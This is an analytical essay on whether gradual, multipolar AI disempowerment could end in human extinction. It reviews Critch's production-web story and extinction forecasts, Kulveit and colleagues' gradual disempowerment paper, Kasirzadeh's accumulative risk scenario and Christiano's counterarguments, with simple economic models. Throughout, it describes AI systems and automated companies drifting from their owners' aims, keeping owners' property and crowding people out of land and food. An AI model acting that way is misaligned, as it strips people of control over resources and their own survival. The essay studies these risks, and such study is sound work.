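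Alexander left open whether humanity would survive. He thought an automated corporation might destroy South America if that were profitable, since it would be trying to maximise shareholder value and wouldn't need the shareholders to be alive. It might even be willing to destroy humanity, provided other automated companies took over as investors. But the corporations might set up a rule of law among themselves that might forbid killing everyone. He didn't expect any of these futures, because he thought superintelligence would emerge abruptly from a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it.

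### A less certain ending in 2023

Critch retold the story two years later with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and in this version people have a chance. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them, based on whether one identifiable group created the technology, whether that group expected a major impact, and whether it foresaw or intended harm. The production web falls under "diffusion of responsibility" because no one identifiable group created it.

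Critch and Russell compare the production web to the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the value of the American stock market within minutes. People stepped in afterwards and reversed the damage, but Critch and Russell doubt that this will always be possible. They point to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to shut down or even regulate. They also compare the production web to acacia trees, because certain ants that feed on the trees lose the ability to digest anything else and then have to spend their lives protecting them.

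In this version, the companies learn their goals by imitating human business leaders, and pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status. Life gets better in almost every country at first. Later, farmland, water and oxygen dwindle at an alarming rate, and people have to decide when and how to physically shut the companies down. In the best case, they succeed but endure decades of economic disruption and deprivation, possibly including famine. In the worst case, they fight a war against the companies, or die out before they can organise a defence.

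The best case is hard to reconcile with an earlier passage in the same story, where people find that they can't stop the companies from operating. Still, it describes an outcome that the 2021 versions rule out, in which humanity survives and regains control after terrible losses. The story therefore supports a weaker conclusion than they do. An automated economy could threaten everyone's life, but people might still be able to act before the end.

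Critch and Russell's proposals depend on humanity still having room to intervene. They want institutions to monitor the automated economy as a whole and regularly check whether humanity could still shut it down or redirect it.

### Critch's forecasts

Critch's own expectations have been much gloomier than the 2023 story. He has published probabilities at least three times: in the discussion of the 2021 post, in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), and in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (October 2024), which gives the most detail.

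| Date | Extinction by the slow, multipolar route | Takeover by, or extinction from, an uncontrolled AI system | Humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | at least 10% this century | about 3% at most | no figure |
| May 2023 | about 50% | 15–25% | about 20% over 50 years |
| October 2024 | 50% | 35% | about 15% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Critch gave the 2021 figures as betting prices. He would buy a bet on the slow route at 10 per cent and sell one on a takeover by a single system at 3 per cent, so his real estimate for the slow route may have been well above 10. The 35 per cent covers loss of control over any of the first few artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems, meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Even so, he had clearly become more pessimistic about sudden loss of control. He attributed part of the increase up to May 2023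 to Microsoft, which he thought was releasing AI products recklessly.

In his 2024 forecast, Critch gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would arrive before the end of 2029. He put the chance of extinction through early loss of control at 35 per cent, including a 28 per cent chance that events before 2030 would make extinction certain, with everyone dead before 2040. He put the chance of extinction by the slow route at 50 per cent, including a 40 per cent chance that it would become certain between 2030 and 2040, with the last survivors dying between 2040 and 2050.

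He adds the two figures to reach 85 per cent because the slow route applies only if the early disaster doesn't happen. This makes him more pessimistic about the slow route than the figure of 50 suggests. He gives humanity a 65 per cent chance of getting through the early stage. The probability that it then dies out anyway is

P(slow extinction | no early extinction) = 0.50 / 0.65 ≈ 0.77.

So even if the first AGI systems followed instructions, Critch would still put the probability of extinction at about three in four.

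His figure was still 85 per cent in November 2024, when he appeared on the Doom Debates podcast episode *Andrew Critch vs. Liron Shapira* (2024), and no later public revision is easy to find. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cautions that there is no scientific way to determine such odds, and that some people who quote a probability of "doom" mean extinction, while others include lesser disasters. Critch's meaning is clear, since he counts only futures in which every human is dead, but his odds are no more scientific than anyone else's. He explains why he thinks a slow route to extinction is possible, without offering a calculation that would lead another person to 50 per cent rather than 20.

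### People who would let it happen

By 2024 Critch was calling the slow route "industrial dehumanization." He distinguishes between a machine economy and a human economy. The machine economy consists of industries that machines need to exist, such as mining, materials, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The human economy consists of industries that serve people rather than machines, including healthcare, education, entertainment and agriculture. He forecasts that the machine economy will flourish while the human economy declines. Because the human economy includes agriculture, its decline would mean less food for people as well as fewer jobs.

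He expects governments and companies to allow this because some people will accept it. He calls their attitude successionism, the acceptance of machines as a successor species even though people will die out within our lifetimes as a result. He expects 1 to 10 per cent of people to tolerate the process and to gain power as it goes on, until they die too.

Critch lists six attitudes that can lead to human extinction. Some people care only about their own goals or their tribe's, and others can't think beyond a short-term aim. Misanthropes think humanity deserves to die out. Some transhumanists, who want technology to carry life beyond its human form, would sacrifice humanity to achieve that. People in love with an AI companion may come to find sacrificing humanity beautiful, and people who regard AI systems as humanity's children may see humanity's extinction as the normal succession of generations.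 People with these different views could all work on the same project without telling one another what they believed.

His evidence comes from conversations with hundreds of colleagues in AI. He believes that more than 1 per cent of developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, are comfortable with causing human extinction in pursuit of other goals. Many told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive. That is disturbing if it is even roughly right, but it is his impression of a single profession, and weak evidence of what landowners, voters or generals would accept.

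The six attitudes also differ in how much they explain. Critch's example of short-sightedness is an oil executive who ignores global warming. The executive hasn't accepted anyone's extinction. He might help to start the process, but he would have good reason to oppose it once his own food ran short. Only people willing to give up their own lives and their families' would lack that reason, and they are presumably far fewer. Even on Critch's highest estimate, at least 90 per cent of humanity would not be willing. His argument works only if the willing minority gains power faster than the others realise what is happening.

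Successionism changes the explanation Critch gave in 2021, in which extinction results from a failure to agree and every board wishes the others would stop. In his later story, the process is "effectively consensual" for at least a small fraction of people. This is why he thinks obedient AI wouldn't be enough to save humanity. For example, if the owner of a wheat field wants a factory there, an obedient machine will build one.

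His remedy is to strengthen the industries that need living customers, so that they have the money and the motive to lobby for policies that keep people alive. He co-founded a healthcare company partly for this reason.

### What happens to the food

Critch's story is more definite about the result than any other story of gradual loss of control. He writes that everyone dies, most probably by 2050, from pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict, or all three.

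Armed conflict is the ending Critch has described most clearly. The 2021 post includes a story in which two countries deter each other with systems that detect an attack and retaliate with everything they have. One system malfunctions, starting a war that kills everyone. Putting people in charge of the launch doesn't help, because they have public orders to retaliate and the system has given them false information. Critch also sketches a slow war, in which each side reluctantly builds more and more robots to hunt the other's citizens until nobody is left.

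Critch says much less about depletion, although every version of the production web ends with it. The three resources that run out are farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen. No version explains which would run out first, how quickly farmland or drinking water would disappear, or what would consume the oxygen. Whether industry could use up that much oxygen is a question of physics. The dates for the last deaths come from the 2024 forecast, and Critch doesn't derive them from any estimate of how fast an automated economy would grow.

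It is also unclear why nobody secures food and water. People enter the crisis with generous pensions and very cheap goods, and a gradual decline would give them years of warning. In version 1d, a DAO already runs farms that feed a large share of humanity for free, and Critch doesn't describe those farms closing. The most natural explanation within the story is that the free homes and food were meant to win people over, and had no further use once people could no longer interfere. Critch and Russell add that once the loop has closed, the companies have no business incentive to protect people, because they don't need them as workers or customers.

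A lack of incentive explains why the companies might neglect people, but not why all of them would, including those whose owners are going hungry. In his replies to critics, Critch argued that automated companies find it easy to agree on a simple aim such as producing more, but hard to agree on a complicated one such as protecting human values, so they gradually come to pursue the simple one. Christiano, among others, doubted that competition would starve anyone, because he thought keeping people alive would take so few resources.

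Critch also suggests, in passing, that people can't survive without power. When a reader asked how people could protect their industries without economic, political or military power, Critch answered that they couldn't. "Almost by definition", he wrote, they have to keep some economic or political power over machines to avoid extinction. He put their chance of keeping it at about 15 per cent, the same figure he gives for survival, so he assigns no separate probability to a future in which people lose all their power and go on living.

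## Does the gradual disempowerment argument predict extinction?

Critch expects powerless people to die out, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, consider surviving without power a catastrophe in itself. Most of their argument is about how this could happen without anyone plotting it or any AI disobeying. They also think extinction is plausible, but discuss it far less.

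The gradual disempowerment argument starts from the premise that economies, states and cultures have always depended on people. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is fairly steady at around 70 per cent. (Economists can count GDP as income or as spending, so the two figures needn't add up to 100.) Nobody needs to care whether someone in a rich city gets her coffee for her to be able to buy one. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply it because they want wages, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work too.

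The argument has six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems useful partly on purpose, for example by voting, and partly without trying, because the systems run on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
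4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make another worse.
6. If they all drift, people will probably end up disempowered, and with enough disempowerment even feeding and protecting themselves may become impossible. That would be an existential catastrophe.

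People influence governments visibly through elections, strikes and boycotts. Kulveit and colleagues think the influence people have without planning it, because governments need their taxes and labor, matters more. They also think people underrate this influence because they have never seen a society without it. A government funded by income tax has a reason to educate its citizens, and it needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did the policing, any government could be in that position.

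Culture has also had a crude safeguard, because beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities. An ideology that AI systems pass to one another doesn't need living believers, so it could do people much more harm before it died out.

A system that makes up for another's failure can come under more strain itself. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a basic income. People can still buy things, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. The companies can spend some of their growing wealth on lobbying against the tax. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because the state now has to protect people from the economy while rival states push it to automate too.

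### Losing a share, then losing a living

In what the authors call relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth and may even get richer. Wages shrink towards nothing as a share of the economy, but people can live on shares, government payments or a basic income. AI systems control a growing share of resources and make more of the decisions. Eventually, almost all economic activity might go into building computers and running calculations that no person understands and that serve no human purpose. GDP would grow rapidly throughout. The authors consider this an enormous loss even if nobody lives worse than today, because people could no longer direct resources to the ends they choose.

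In their examples from culture and politics, people survive comfortably but without power. Human culture might become marginal beside machine culture, much as many Indigenous cultures in North America remain marginal in the countries around them, even though they are in some ways more vibrant than ever, with more elaborate traditional art and closer ties between tribes. Elections would continue and crime might fall, but politicians would turn to AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them, and the police could head off a protest before it began.

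In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich by standard measures. One cause is that AI systems may outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. If AI systems also use these resources more efficiently, there will be economic pressure to divert the resources from human uses. The price of necessities can then rise even as the economy produces more goods overall.

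A small calculation shows how someone could get richer every year and still go hungry. Say her income is Y and her necessities cost C, and that they grow each year at rates g and h, with h larger than g. She can afford the necessities for

t = ln(Y/C) / ln((1 + h)/(1 + g)) years.

In an invented case, her income starts at 50 times the price of the necessities she needs. Her income rises by 5 per cent a year and their price by 15 per cent, so after about 43 years her income no longer covers them. By then it is eight times what it was, and she could buy eight times as much of anything whose price had stayed the same. A relative loss can turn into an absolute one in this way because other buyers' incomes grow faster than hers, and those buyers set the price of land.

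Neglect is another cause. If human customers account for a tiny share of spending, markets may stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that keep people alive. A plant that makes chlorine for drinking water might switch to a chemical that chip factories buy. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen unevenly, with prices rising first and some necessities becoming unavailable later. Because machine thinking would be cheap, people could have plenty of other things, such as virtual worlds full of AI companions and drugs for pleasant states of mind, while running short of food.

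Finally, people might lose all say in economic decisions because markets had become too fast and complicated for them to follow or regulate. The authors compare people to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". The comparison conveys powerlessness well but fits badly with the rest of the passage. Cattle get enough to eat because the farm needs them, whereas the people in this story go short because nobody needs them.

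People are also still alive in the later accounts of absolute disempowerment, which cover culture and the state. In the account of culture, AI systems manipulate people so reliably that taking part in culture becomes a form of "behavioral management". In the account of the state, a self-serving state treats its citizens as threats or inconveniences, and they struggle to keep some autonomy and dignity. These lives are terrible, and such a state might well kill people, but the authors don't describe it doing so.

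### From flourishing to extinction

Kulveit and colleagues make their claim about extinction at the end of the executive summary. They reason that disempowerment would be global and permanent, and that human flourishing takes substantial resources on a global scale, so disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes". They don't say what the similar outcomes are. After the summary, they mention extinction only when describing other people's work, including Critch's forecast and an argument by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks that evolution will favour selfish AI systems. In their conclusion, they warn of harms that are hard to imagine in advance and of a position from which people may be unable to recover, but they don't mention anyone dying.

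The premise about flourishing supports a prediction of poverty much better than a prediction of extinction. People need more resources to flourish than to stay alive. If flourishing takes a lot of resources, people can easily end up with too little to flourish. But as long as they have enough to stay alive, they live in want, which is the second of the four endings set out earlier. A prediction of extinction needs a further reason to expect their resources to fall below what they need to survive, and the large amount they need to flourish doesn't provide one.

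Even R falling below S wouldn't be enough to cause extinction, because S depends on how many people there are to feed. If each of N people needs an amount s, then S = s × N. When R falls below S, some people die, N shrinks, and the remaining resources may be enough for the survivors. Extinction requires R to fall below s × M, where M is the smallest number of people who could keep a population going. A shortage could cause the worst famine in history and still leave R far above that level.

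The bidding mechanism weakens this objection. In an ordinary famine, deaths eventually reduce the demand for food, which makes it cheaper for the survivors. In a machine economy, AI systems would be the main buyers of land and energy, so human deaths would barely affect prices. R could keep falling as the population fell.

Someone who already owns a field, though, doesn't have to bid for it, and someone with a large enough stake in the AI companies would see her income rise along with the price of land. Bidding could kill everyone only if these people lost their property too. "Gradual Disempowerment" touches on this by citing the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who considered a future in which competition from AI makes necessities unaffordable and may leave people too weak to defend their property rights. So the case for extinction depends at least as much on what happens to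 ownership as on the price of necessities.

The words "global" and "permanent" support a prediction of extinction more than the premise about flourishing does. If people are powerless everywhere, no outside country can send grain or take in refugees, and if they stay powerless forever, even unlikely disasters have unlimited time to happen. If, for illustration, a powerless humanity had a 5 per cent chance of dying out each century, its chance of lasting 5,000 years would be 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. This calculation assumes the risk never falls, but a stable machine civilization might make some disasters rarer, even if it didn't do so for people's sake.

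Extinction would be easier to explain if AI systems had aims of their own. The research group AI Impacts has argued that mass unemployment need not lead to extinction, since an AI that cared about people could take every job and still look after them. But it expects the two to often be the same problem, because powerful AI agents with their own agendas would get their way, either in one decisive step or through many small, familiar ones. An agent that wanted the last farmland would have a reason to take it. Kulveit and colleagues deliberately leave out such agents to show that people could lose control even if every AI system did what its users asked. This makes their case for disempowerment more general, but they can say less about why anyone would take the last farmland.

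Some readers have drawn a firmer conclusion than the authors did. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, welcomed the paper and wrote that humans were unlikely to survive such a process for long.

In July 2025 the authors published a new version of the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading venue in the field, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Its lay summary ends with the same sentence about extinction, word for word, that ended the executive summary in January. The new title is blunter than the January one, which referred to "systemic existential risks from incremental AI development", but the abstract is slightly milder in one place. The January abstract warned that AI systems might pursue bad outcomes "more aggressively" than people do, while the July abstract warns that they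 might "amplify existing misalignments". Both abstracts call the permanent disempowerment of humanity an existential catastrophe, and neither mentions extinction.

### What the authors have said since

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the six authors, discussed the end state at length in an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and runs a podcast. He said he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't go on collecting some small rent (income from owning things, such as a share of the machine economy) forever, and he called it plausible that they would. He also allowed that people's property rights might hold, and that keeping people alive would be very cheap. He described this as one of the fuzzier parts of the whole story.

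He thinks things might go fairly well for a long time. Goods and services would become very cheap, people would enjoy their luxury apartments, and nobody would have much reason to disempower them further. The frightening phase would come later, once the machine economy had doubled so many times that a basic resource, perhaps land or power, ran short. By then a family living on an acre might look "criminally decadent", because the same sunlight and energy could run millions of virtual beings that the rest of society found more deserving.

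Duvenaud doesn't find this exotic, since people already defend property taxes on the grounds that they push older couples out of houses that are too big for them, to make room for young families. A tax on land could take a family's acre in the same way, without anyone breaking the law. The family would have to pay tax on what the land was worth to the machines, which would answer the earlier point that people don't need to bid for land they already own. In another interview, Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)* (December 2025), Duvenaud returned to how property rights could erode.

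Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud for 80,000 Hours, asked why people wouldn't have secured part of the Earth for themselves by then, when machines could get so much more from space. Duvenaud asked who would be on the other side of that deal. He compared people to monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city. A single government that liked monkeys could fence off a forest for them, but if the city grows one household at a time, somebody eventually lives next to the last trees and wants the space for their children. He thinks the only stable good outcomes probably involve strong global coordination. That also frightens him, because people could get it wrong and be stuck with the result. He expects humanity's influence to shrink as the world's ability to coordinate grows, and he doesn't know whether people will still have a say when the deal is made.

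Duvenaud compares humanity to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had all the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth. As he understands it, they ended up slightly poorer while the country became much richer. Matthew Barnett had already used the same example to argue the other way in a comment on Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). People don't generally think the aristocracy's decline was bad, and Barnett asked whether a gradual and peaceful disempowerment of humanity might be good.

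Aristocrats lost their position without dying out, which is fairly reassuring about survival. But ruined aristocrats, or at least their children, could still find work. Duvenaud similarly points out that people today can rebuild from nothing as long as somebody will pay for their labour. Once nobody will, a person who loses her savings has no obvious way to recover.

Duvenaud also says that even the worst governments killed only a fraction of their populations, and he names Cambodia's as possibly the record. He explains, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." If he is right, AI would remove a protection that has held even under the cruellest rulers, by making people unnecessary. A government would still need some reason to kill people it had no use for, and Duvenaud mainly suggests that it might want their resources or fear the trouble they could cause. He also said that once people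 had negotiated some small niche for themselves, there might not be much pressure to take it away.

Duvenaud puts the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, but he defines doom more broadly than Critch, whose figure of 85 per cent counts only futures in which everyone is dead. Duvenaud means a world in which almost everything he values is gone. He said that people in such a world might not literally be dead, and might exist, for example, as poor digital copies that nobody ever runs. He added that his figure would fall to only 5 or 10 per cent if he thought a future of flourishing, competing machines was valuable in itself. Most of the figure therefore depends on how he values humanity's machine successors, so it doesn't show how likely he thinks people are to survive. It also covers more than gradual disempowerment, which he expects will most likely give way to a faster takeover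 at some point.

His co-author David Krueger puts much more emphasis on extinction. The title of Krueger (2026) begins *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* and adds that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. On the podcast For Humanity, he said there were less than five years left to change course. But these judgements are about AI as a whole, and they could be right even if gradual disempowerment left everyone alive.

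Raymond Douglas, the other lead author, has been more guarded. In *The Slow Way*, the journalist Leighton Woodhouse introduced the gradual route as another path to human extinction. Douglas himself said in the article that if AI can do everything people can, much of what makes civilization work, and makes it good for people, goes "completely out the window". His remark is compatible with extinction, but also with every kind of absolute disempowerment in the paper.

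### When the machines fail too

Unlike all these stories, in which machines do well while people lose out, Kasirzadeh's (2024) *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* describes a gradual catastrophe in which almost everything breaks down. In the usual account of AI risk, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, the disaster is sudden and typically caused by one superintelligent system. Her accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller harms from AI build up and weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, in which emissions that each seem minor may together do irreversible damage.

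Her main example is a thought experiment set in 2040, called the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In this scenario, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into homes through smart mirrors and refrigerators, and use networks of these devices to attack power grids. Nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs are gone, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. A basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc with separate technology and finance.

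None of these problems alone would destroy civilization. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, and already unstable financial markets collapse. People riot, and years of disinformation have left them too distrustful to work together. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organize a common response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

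Kasirzadeh ends the scenario by saying that recovery is extremely difficult and that irreversible collapse is a real possibility. This is slightly short of the ending her hypothesis describes. She gives no death toll and doesn't say whether anyone survives, and her definition of existential risk, which follows Ord's, doesn't require her to specify either.

She does consider the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without anything like extinction. Her answer is that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier civilization. A failure in one region can now spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did when a local health crisis disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to be global. It is a much weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, and the pandemic is an awkward example, because trade and daily life largely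 recovered. (*Philosophical* doubts aside, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also questions the mechanisms behind both this account and the one by Kulveit and colleagues.)

Even a permanent global collapse wouldn't imply extinction, because people depend on infrastructure to different degrees. A village that grows its own food and draws water from a well would lose much less from a failed grid than a large city would.

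A collapse would also shut down the AI systems, because they need electricity, chip factories and working supply chains, all of which fail in Kasirzadeh's scenario. The survivors might be desperately poor, but they wouldn't have to compete with automated companies for farmland or get past a robot police force to form a new government. They could have more say over their own lives than people under relative disempowerment, who are comfortable but powerless. For the collapse to end in extinction, something would still have to kill the survivors. Kasirzadeh's picture of 2040 includes one candidate, small private laboratories that use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, but nobody releases one in the events that follow the blackout.

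## Could people without power be kept alive indefinitely?

Critch expects people to die once they have lost all power over machines. The main reason to doubt this is that keeping them alive would cost so little. An economy thousands of times larger than today's could feed everyone with a tiny fraction of its output. Christiano made this point to Critch in 2021, in an exchange under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Researchers still disagree about whether anyone would keep paying even that much.

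### Why a company would let its owners starve

In the production web, automated companies trade with one another while people run out of food and water. But these companies have shareholders, and Christiano asked why a company that did what its shareholders wanted would let them die. Competition might force the company to produce and invest as efficiently as possible, but that doesn't determine who gets the profits. A pension fund that owns part of a steelmaker can let the steelmaker bargain as hard as it likes and still expect a dividend, which the fund's members can spend on bread. If bread became scarce, an AI system working for those members should try as hard to secure wheat as it had to secure iron ore.

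Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that Christiano was treating it as something a system either has or lacks. He pointed out that small errors multiply, as they do along Alexander's chain of companies. If each of a million decisions preserved 99.99 per cent of what the owners wanted, less than one part in 10⁴³ would be left. The boards in Critch's story accept this loss only to keep up with one another.

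The multiplication works only if nobody corrects the errors along the way. An owner who could step in once a year and demand a dividend would undo much of the drift. Christiano therefore thought Critch's companies had a more basic fault. He argued that a system that takes someone's property and won't give it back when asked is misaligned, even if its owner was happy with each decision it made. This also puzzled him, because Critch had expected companies to solve misalignment in their own systems, which they have every incentive to do.

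Another reader suggested that the two men disagreed about how hard it is to check and correct such a system. If a small team could realign an automated chief executive in a couple of days, the system is only slightly misaligned, and a board that skips this work does so because two days is too long to wait. An agreement among companies to slow down would then save the shareholders. If the work takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, nobody really knew how to align it in the first place, and the shareholders would need better engineering.

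Critch also described how ruthless companies could win even if every AI system obeyed its owner. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a group emerges that cares more about efficient business. The change is too subtle to alarm the leaders of either culture, so they never meet to regulate it. The group's automated companies make its culture richer and eventually a threat to the other, which lets a similar group grow to keep up. By then, neither culture's leaders can rein the groups in. Critch thought the small advantages gained at each step would add up.

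Christiano asked why people who seek power for its own sake should beat people who care about human welfare and invest just as heavily. Critch answered that those who care about welfare would often find it easiest to gain influence by copying the power-seekers or investing in them. He also relied on his argument that companies agree more easily on a simple aim than on a complicated one.

Christiano tested that claim on widget makers in the United States and China. An American company that gave its methods away to Chinese rivals would lose money and shrink. One that sold them for a good price would do well, but selling them for a good price is also what would benefit America. He could see no reason for the two industries to cooperate better than the two countries. Critch suggested that automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less when both gained, but he didn't give an example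 of the kind Christiano had asked for. Without one, it remains unclear why the companies that care least about people should have a lasting advantage. (Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, thought governments would step in long before that.)

### The price of keeping people alive

Christiano also estimated how quickly ruthless investors would pull ahead. If the average investor saves 99 per cent and one family saves only 95 per cent, he wrote, the family's share of the world will have fallen "by about half" by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

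He didn't show his working, and the answer depends on what the family saves a percentage of. If it is income, and everyone earns the same constant return, then wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved. While other people's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000, the family's grows by 10,000^(0.95/0.99), so its share is multiplied by

10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69.

The percentage could also apply to all wealth. Say that everyone's wealth doubles in each period, after which most investors consume 1 per cent of the total and the family consumes 5 per cent. Other people's wealth then grows by a factor of 1.98 per period and the family's by 1.90. Growing 10,000-fold takes about 13.5 periods, and the family's share is multiplied by

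(1.90/1.98)^13.5 ≈ 0.57.

This is closer to Christiano's "about half". On either reading, the family has lost much of its share but become thousands of times richer.

The same growth makes it cheap to support everyone. People today consume less than the world economy produces, so in an economy 10,000 times larger, the same consumption would take at most 0.01 per cent of output.

Critch agreed that the long-run cost was tiny, but he was worried about the early years, when it isn't. A simple model shows how much the timing matters. Two blocs start out equal and earn the same return on their capital. One invests everything it produces. The other spends a fixed amount c each year on its people and invests the rest. If each bloc's output at the start is Y₀, the size of the caring bloc relative to its rival eventually settles at

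1 − c/Y₀.

If people consume 70 per cent of output when the race begins, the caring bloc ends up only 30 per cent as large as its rival and could easily lose a war. If the race begins after the economy has grown tenfold, the same amount of consumption is 7 per cent of output, and the caring bloc ends up 93 per cent as large, which would leave it at little disadvantage.

Critch has a point about the early years. But to gain the larger advantage, the ruthless bloc would have to stop feeding its own people at the beginning, when they still do much of the work and can vote, strike or refuse to fight. By the time it could safely abandon them, it would gain much less.

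Christiano thought other forces would outweigh these differences in saving anyway. Taxes already move far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little, and wars take far more from the losers. If competition did kill people, he expected it to happen through a war between blocs, or through a race into space in which nobody's property was safe. Critch agreed that these were dangers. By the end, they disagreed less about what it would cost to support people than about whether humanity would manage to make the necessary bargains.

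The figure of 0.01 per cent leaves out land, whose price can rise faster than a family's income. If land prices rose in line with total wealth, Christiano's family could still afford 57 to 69 per cent as much land as before, but a family on a fixed pension could afford only one ten-thousandth as much. To be safe, people would need an income that grew with the machine economy, or land that nobody could take from them.

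### When work no longer pays for food

Most people's income now comes from work. In January 2025 the economics writer Matthew Barnett explained in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* how wages could fall below the cost of staying alive. He used a standard model of production,

Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c, with a + b + c = 1,

where Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the extra output that one more worker would produce. If AI systems can do any job, then building more of them has the same effect on wages as adding more workers.

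If labour and capital both grow by a factor of m while land stays fixed, the wage is multiplied by m^(−c). With invented values of 0.1 for c and 10,000 for m, wages fall to about 40 per cent of their old level unless better technology makes up the difference.

Technology has more than made up the difference since the Industrial Revolution, and Barnett thinks it could keep doing so for many years after AI can do every job, but not forever. If productivity grew by only 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Progress has to slow down at some point, and the shortage of land and energy would then lower wages.

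In the past, when wages fell too low, workers starved, labour became scarce and wages recovered. AI removes this floor on wages, because more AI systems can take the place of workers who die. Wages can then fall to the cost of running an AI system that does the same work, which may be much less than the cost of feeding a person.

Some economists answer that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Even someone who is worse than a machine at every task gains by specialising in the task where she is least far behind, and trading. Barnett accepts this but points out that the gain may be too small to live on. If a day's work buys her one slice of bread, she is better off than without trade but will still starve. He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

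Other economists are more hopeful. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides work into tasks of differing complexity and treats wages as the result of a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. As machines improve, they take over more complex tasks. If enough tasks always remain beyond them, wages may rise forever, but if those tasks run out, labour eventually stops being scarce. In the economics newsletter Empiricrafting, one of two economists put a 71 per cent chance on real wages being higher a century after human-level AI than they are today. People might still prefer a human priest or waiter, for instance, and pay well for one even if wages made up a tiny part of all income. The other thought the outcome depended too much on how the transition went to make a prediction.

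People can also live well without wages, as many retired people do. Barnett later wrote *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) with two colleagues at Mechanize. They still think wages may fall below subsistence, but they expect most people to become vastly better off, because people also have income from investments and other sources. Mechanize sells automation, so it stands to gain if readers believe this. Still, collapsing wages alone would not starve anyone who owned, and could keep, a reasonable share of the machine economy.

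### Owners who can't defend what they own

Many people own almost nothing, however. According to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, about 25 per cent of Americans have no wealth or are in debt overall, and 42 per cent own no shares. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. An ageing house near Kansas City would be of little use to a robot factory. But the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which might become very valuable if factories and solar panels began to fill the country.

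Until now, people without capital have benefited when others accumulated it. A carpenter with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so each additional hammer earns its owner less, while carpenters' wages rise. Robots would end this, because there would always be another robot to use the hammer. Trammell and Patel expect the share of income that goes to owners of capital, which has ranged from 20 to 40 per cent in rich countries, to rise to 100 per cent. Nearly everything would eventually belong to those who started out rich, saved the most and invested for the long run. Christiano's family, saving 95 per cent while others save 99, would slowly see its share of wealth shrink.

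Poor countries would be in a similar position to poor households, because they have been catching up with rich countries by putting their workers to better use, and that would no longer help them. So even if every court protected property perfectly, a large part of humanity would depend on taxes or charity to stay alive. Trammell and Patel propose a steeply progressive global tax on capital, though their concern is inequality rather than starvation.

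The tax needed to keep people alive would be much smaller. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that a very small tax could support everybody in extraordinary comfort if people stayed in control and could enforce it, but he doesn't expect them to. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared relying on human property law in a world of superintelligent machines to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

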